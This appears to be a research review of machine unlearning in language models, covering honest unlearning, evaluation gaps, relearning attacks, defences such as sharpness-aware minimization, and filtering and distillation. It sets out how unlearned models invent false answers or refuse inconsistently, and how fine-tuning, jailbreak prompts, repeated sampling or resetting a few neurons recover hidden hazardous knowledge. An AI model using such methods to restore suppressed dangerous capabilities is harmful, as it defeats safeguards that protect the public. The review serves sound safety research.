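In TOFU, Hina Ameen's father is an estate agent and her mother is a doctor. After NPO, a model answered that they were a research scientist and a counsellor, then began a new sentence with the German word "Unterscheidung". After SimNPO, it gave the same false jobs and stopped. A retrained model also gave false jobs, journalist and schoolteacher, so SimNPO's invented answer is a success when judged against retraining.

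Gu, Du and colleagues, including Liu, count such an answer as a failure in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026). They call unlearning honest if the model keeps its utility and honesty on retained knowledge and consistently admits ignorance of what it has forgotten. Under this definition, it is dishonest to invent a substitute, or to refuse a question and then answer it when the user asks again. The definition covers only outputs, so a model can "lie" without intending to. This definition seems a better standard than retraining for medical or safety questions, where a confident guess could hurt someone. In one example, an RMU model invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, while an NPO model repeated abnormal tokens.

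Gu and colleagues tested nine methods on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and all of them failed to meet the standards. In one experiment, they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, to the multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and related methods, including NPO, often chose E. They kept choosing it when its text was replaced with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California", so the choice didn't show that they were admitting ignorance. When the options were shuffled, NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the California sentence 18%, about what guessing would produce.

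Training a model to answer "I don't know" didn't solve the problem either. One such method produced many refusals, but the model still scored well on the multiple-choice questions, so the training had only hidden its knowledge. When the same training was applied after RMU, the model refused 63% of questions, but it refused only 26% of questions both initially and when asked again.

Their proposed fix, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), also starts from an unlearned model. They take 20 prompts that the RMU model refused and record its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They then train the model to produce similar activations, instead of RMU's random ones, whenever it reads forget-set material. This took about six minutes on two graphics processors, and the model refused 45% of questions both times. When they started from a model unlearned with BLUR, another method,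 it refused 63%.

That is a clear improvement, although the RMU version still failed to refuse consistently on more than half the questions. Gu and colleagues used only WMDP and did not examine relearning attacks in any depth. A refusal is honest only if the model no longer has the knowledge, and their main evidence for that is a low multiple-choice score.

### Scores that miss the damage

Such scores can mislead, as *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed with twelve methods on a Llama 3 model. In the paper's example, models unlearned with NPO and RMU choose a wrong option on a WMDP question, which counts as successful forgetting, but produce nonsense when they have to write an answer. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2025) had already called the evaluation of outputs inadequate and proposed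 measures of token diversity, sentence meaning and factual correctness.

Fan and colleagues added tests in which the model writes its own answers, including one on following instructions and one on school maths. They sorted the methods into three families. NPO and SimNPO drive a model's predictions away from its original ones, RMU scrambles its internal representations, and "I don't know" training teaches it to refuse. NPO kept about as much utility as RMU on multiple-choice tests, but much less on written ones. For forgetting and utility combined, they generally ranked RMU's family highest, refusal training next and NPO's family last, although NPO's family held up better against relearning attacks. Liu's group therefore ranked its own approach last, with SimNPO the best method in that family.

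Refusal training also looked better on tests that required written answers. One version, which trains a model to prefer a refusal to its original answer, had seemed to offer no advantage on MMLU, but on the written tests it scored about as well as the original model.

Scores can also miss knowledge that remains after unlearning. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) broke cybersecurity knowledge into separate concepts and found that question accuracy gave a false sense of success because some concepts, such as reconnaissance, were largely unaffected. Gradient ascent and NPO weakened other targeted concepts, but they also damaged concepts the model was meant to keep. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning" on TOFU, in which the standard scores fall almost to zero while the model still gives the sensitive information in different words. NPO can easily cause this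 because lowering the probability of one wording shifts probability to others with a similar meaning.

### Traces on unrelated questions

A model may show signs of unlearning even when it answers unrelated questions fluently. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell original models from unlearned ones. It was over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to detect. According to slides by Chen and colleagues, the signs are especially clear in the activations just before the model's final output. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, since ordinary chatbot users see only text. The classifier needs training examples from both original and unlearned models, although the slides report that detection often carries over from one model to another.

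A trace shows that the change reached beyond the unlearning scope, though it is not in itself a loss of utility. An attacker could also use it to choose which models are worth trying to reverse. Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, consider a more direct risk, that an outsider could infer which items a developer had removed. If someone asked a company to erase their records, the erasure might then reveal that the company once held them.

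## Whether forgotten knowledge can be recovered

Liu explains the problem in his slides with a story about a mother who asks her son to take the rubbish out to the bin. The bin is far away, so he hides the rubbish in his bedroom, and she praises him because she can't see any in the house. Later she notices a smell. She gives the family dog a small sample of rubbish to sniff, and the dog finds the rest.

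The dog and his sample stand for a relearning attack, in which someone who can change an unlearned model's weights fine-tunes it on a few examples of the forgotten material. The model should learn little beyond what those examples contain if unlearning removed the knowledge, but it can recover much more if unlearning only hid it. In another of Liu's illustrations, a developer makes a model forget several people's ID numbers. After someone fine-tunes the model on other people's names and numbers, it gives out one of the forgotten numbers, which can't have come from the new data.

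Liu's group measured how few texts are needed to restore forgotten knowledge. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used NPO, which trains a model away from its earlier answers, to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell to 26%, about chance level. Training for one pass over 20 texts from the forget set raised it to 43%, and one pass over 40 raised it to 61%, close to its level before unlearning.

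### Unlearning as a contest

Their defence is a min-max problem like those in adversarial robustness, except that the attacker changes the weights instead of the input:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The attacker changes the weights by δ, whose size is at most ρ. A low forget loss ℓ_f means that the model has forgotten, so the attacker chooses δ to raise it. The developer looks for weights θ at which even the worst δ raises ℓ_f only slightly, while keeping the retain loss ℓ_r low.

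Nobody can search every possible δ for a model with billions of weights. For small changes, though, a straight line approximates the loss well:

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_\theta\ell_f(\theta)$$

The last term is largest when δ points along the gradient and has the full length ρ, which gives δ* = ρ∇ℓ_f / ‖∇ℓ_f‖. Putting δ* back into the formula turns the contest into an ordinary minimization:

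$$\min_\theta\;\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta\ell_f(\theta)\|_2+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The new term penalizes steep slopes, so training favours weights in a flat region of the forget loss. Suppose the loss near a minimum rises by ½cx², where x is the distance from the minimum and c is the curvature. With a curvature of 100, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. With a curvature of 1, the same step raises it by 0.005, so an attacker has to move much further to undo the forgetting. The slope is zero at either minimum, but training seldom stops exactly there. At a distance of 0.01, the slope is 1 with the higher curvature and 0.01 with the lower, so the penalty is a hundred times larger in the first case.

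Other researchers had developed this technique, called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), to help models perform well on new data. Each training step computes the gradient of the forget loss, moves the weights a distance ρ along it, and computes the gradient again at that point. It then updates the original weights using the second gradient and the retain gradient. SAM therefore adds one gradient calculation per step, and Fan and colleagues needed only 125 steps to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity material with NPO.

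### How much retraining the defence withstands

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions before and after relearning, averaged over five random draws of attack data. Lower is better, except in the MMLU column. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

| Method | MMLU | No attack | 20 texts | 40 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
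| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

SAM with NPO works very well against an attack using 20 texts but mostly fails against one using 60. If the original model scored about 65%, as in the SimNPO experiments, the 60-text attack undoes roughly three-quarters of the forgetting. The defense is therefore a modest obstacle, because anyone who can find 20 relevant texts can probably find 60. Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss, including randomly changing the weights and averaging them during training. With these methods, accuracy after 60 texts was between 57% and 60%.

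RMU was the easiest method to reverse, and SAM helped it least. RMU updates only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while the attacker can retrain all 32. A developer who chooses RMU for its utility therefore gets less protection against relearning.

On MUSE, Fan and colleagues attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had unlearned BBC news and an ICLM model of the same size that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. Unlearning with NPO had cut both models' verbatim recall scores to zero. After relearning, the news model scored 56.6 with plain NPO and 51.5 with SAM, compared with 58.3 before any unlearning, so the attack restored almost 90% of the original score despite the SAM defence. The books model recovered to 67.5 with plain NPO and 58.4 with SAM, out of an original 99.6. The paper gives the size of these attacks as 75 to 125 samples in the text but 200 to 600 in a chart's caption.

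Increasing ρ to resist a stronger attacker can also damage knowledge the model should keep. When Fan and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 for the Harry Potter model, verbatim recall after the attack fell only to 53.0, while the score on material the model should have kept dropped from 35.5 to 23.9. At 0.001, the attack recovered slightly more text than it did with no defence.

SAM also helped against jailbreaks. An optimized adversarial prompt undid much of the forgetting from plain NPO, but had no measurable effect when SAM was added. Under attack, the plain NPO model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer were almost the same as before unlearning, while SAM changed those predictions too.

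The inventors ran these tests themselves, using attacks of a few dozen to a few hundred samples. An attacker who knew about the defence could presumably adapt to it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that, as of July 2026, no standard benchmark tested unlearned models against adaptive attackers who have the weights.

Liu's slides list a second defence, from *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), which he wrote with Changsheng Wang and others. It deals more with accidents than with attacks, such as when a customer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and brings back forgotten material. The method adds a penalty based on invariant risk minimization, a technique for finding one solution that suits several training settings at once. The penalty is meant to leave the model in a state that later fine-tuning is unlikely to disturb.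 The defence was trained with only one fine-tuning dataset, but it also worked against fine-tuning on others, including maths and sentiment analysis. On WMDP and MUSE, it resisted such fine-tuning better than NPO and RMU did. It offers less reassurance against deliberate fine-tuning on hazardous text.

### Whether the attack finds knowledge or adds it

A successful relearning attack doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that such tests often add new information to the model, which makes it hard to distinguish knowledge the model retained from knowledge the test added. The WMDP attacks are open to this objection because their texts and questions were both about biosecurity.

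Fan and colleagues partly answer this by also fine-tuning the unlearned models on 60 examples of news, school maths problems or sentences labelled by sentiment. Any biosecurity knowledge that returns after training on school maths must already have been in the model. NPO with SAM again held up better than NPO alone.

A cleaner test is to fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the facts it should have lost, then ask about others that nobody could work out from the first set. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge had survived.

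Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested for forgotten knowledge without retraining the models. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they examined publicly available models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. According to 凤凰网, there were 23 models. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers, instead of asking it to pick A, B, C or D. Fourteen of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This test doesn't train the model, so the objection about added information doesn't apply.

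They also studied how unlearning hides knowledge. With the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger and scrambles the computation that follows. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a tamper-resistance method called TAR, the right answer seems to take shape partway through the layers, and the model suppresses it near the output. Neurons that were active on every kind of text before unlearning fired 3 to 50 times as strongly afterward, and hundreds of times as strongly with TAR.

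Each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. This restores a little of the original model, but a few dozen neurons seem too few to hold the answers themselves. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction of change from the model's internal activations, and the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

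Nine models did not keep the right answer ranked first for most of those questions. They may have lost more of the knowledge, or it may remain in a form this test doesn't detect.

### Recovery by asking

Chatbot users can't change a model's weights, but they may recover forgotten information by asking the same question repeatedly. Most tests of unlearning record only the model's most probable answer, whereas chatbots usually pick each word with some randomness. *Leak@k* (2025), on which Liu worked with Mingyi Hong's group, measures how much forgotten information appears when a model answers the same question k times. If one answer in twenty leaks a fact and the answers are independent, ten tries will expose it about 40% of the time, and fifty tries about 92%. *Leak@k* found that repeated sampling reliably recovered information that had seemed gone under the usual test. This happened on the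 TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks, for almost all the methods the paper covered.

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), also from Liu's group, found that ordinary unlearning could remove a sensitive fact from a reasoning model's final answer but not from its written reasoning steps. The paper extends RMU to those steps, which reduced the leaks in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Liu warns in his slides that unlearning can also damage a model's ability to reason.

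In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried more persistent questioning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's invented authors and then made it forget two of them. A second language model wrote questions in eight styles and revised the ones that failed. A third scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.2 counted as leaks. AltPO, in the table, combines negative feedback on the true answers with positive feedback on plausible alternatives.

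| Method | TOFU forget quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.92 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.92 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.77 | 84.3% |

SimNPO's forget quality is almost perfect, yet its leak rate is only about 13 points below that of a model that has unlearned nothing. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), the researchers' November post on Microsoft Research's blog, presents the work as evidence that a model can seem to forget knowledge that can still be recovered.

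The gap is probably real, but the leak rates look too high. The threshold of 0.2 is low, and when a person checked ten replies, the judge was wrong about three, including two plausible but false answers that it had counted as leaks. The paper's main example is the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the SimNPO model correctly gave as Kuwait City. A model never trained on him might guess that from his surname. Asking the same questions of a model retrained without the two authors would show how many of the "leaks" are such guesses. The results also come from one small model and 40 questions. When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages, without adaptive questioning, under 3% of replies counted as leaks on a different measure based on word overlap.

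Even a perfectly unlearned model could retrieve forgotten information from elsewhere in a company's product. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that an AI agent may keep copies in search indexes, caches, long-term memory and tool records. They would count a removal as successful only if it held after later updates and interactions, which a single test on the day of unlearning can't establish.

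### Filtering the data or starting a fresh model

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could instead keep the model from learning it. Researchers have tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after training, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. By comparison, 60 texts were enough to largely defeat SAM. Even if each had been 10,000 tokens long, the attack would have used 600,000 tokens, a five-hundredth as many. The models and tests differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the difference is too big to dismiss.

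Filtering the training data added less than 1% to the computation, which is a small addition for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. Applying it to an existing model requires repeating the whole training run. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt, and the filtered models could still use it.

A filtered model also cannot help a vaccine researcher who has good reason to ask about the excluded material. Anthropic and AE Studio have tried to solve this problem with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into groups, one for each category of knowledge with both good and bad uses. When the model learns from text in one of those categories, only the matching group changes, so a developer can later remove that group. GRAM is meant to provide the benefit of many separately filtered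 models while requiring only one to be trained. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic had not used GRAM in any of its production models.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers a way to repair a model after training. It first reports an experiment in which a model was trained to imitate the outputs of another that had never seen the unwanted material. This is close to the ideal that approximate unlearning aims for, but a little fine-tuning still restored the unwanted abilities. Matching a retrained model's answers is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

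Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. When a student with random starting weights learned from an unlearned model, it picked up the behaviour without the hidden abilities. Liu compares this to a family moving to a new house and leaving the rubbish behind. A version that needs less computation starts the student as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise makes the forgotten abilities harder to recover, but the student then needs more training to repair the damage. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining with perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

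That much computation could be reasonable for removing hazardous knowledge once, before a model's release. The approach would be of little use to a company with 30 days to answer an erasure request. Even with 60% of the computation needed for retraining, a model the size of Llama 2 70B would occupy more than 1,400 chips for all 30 days.
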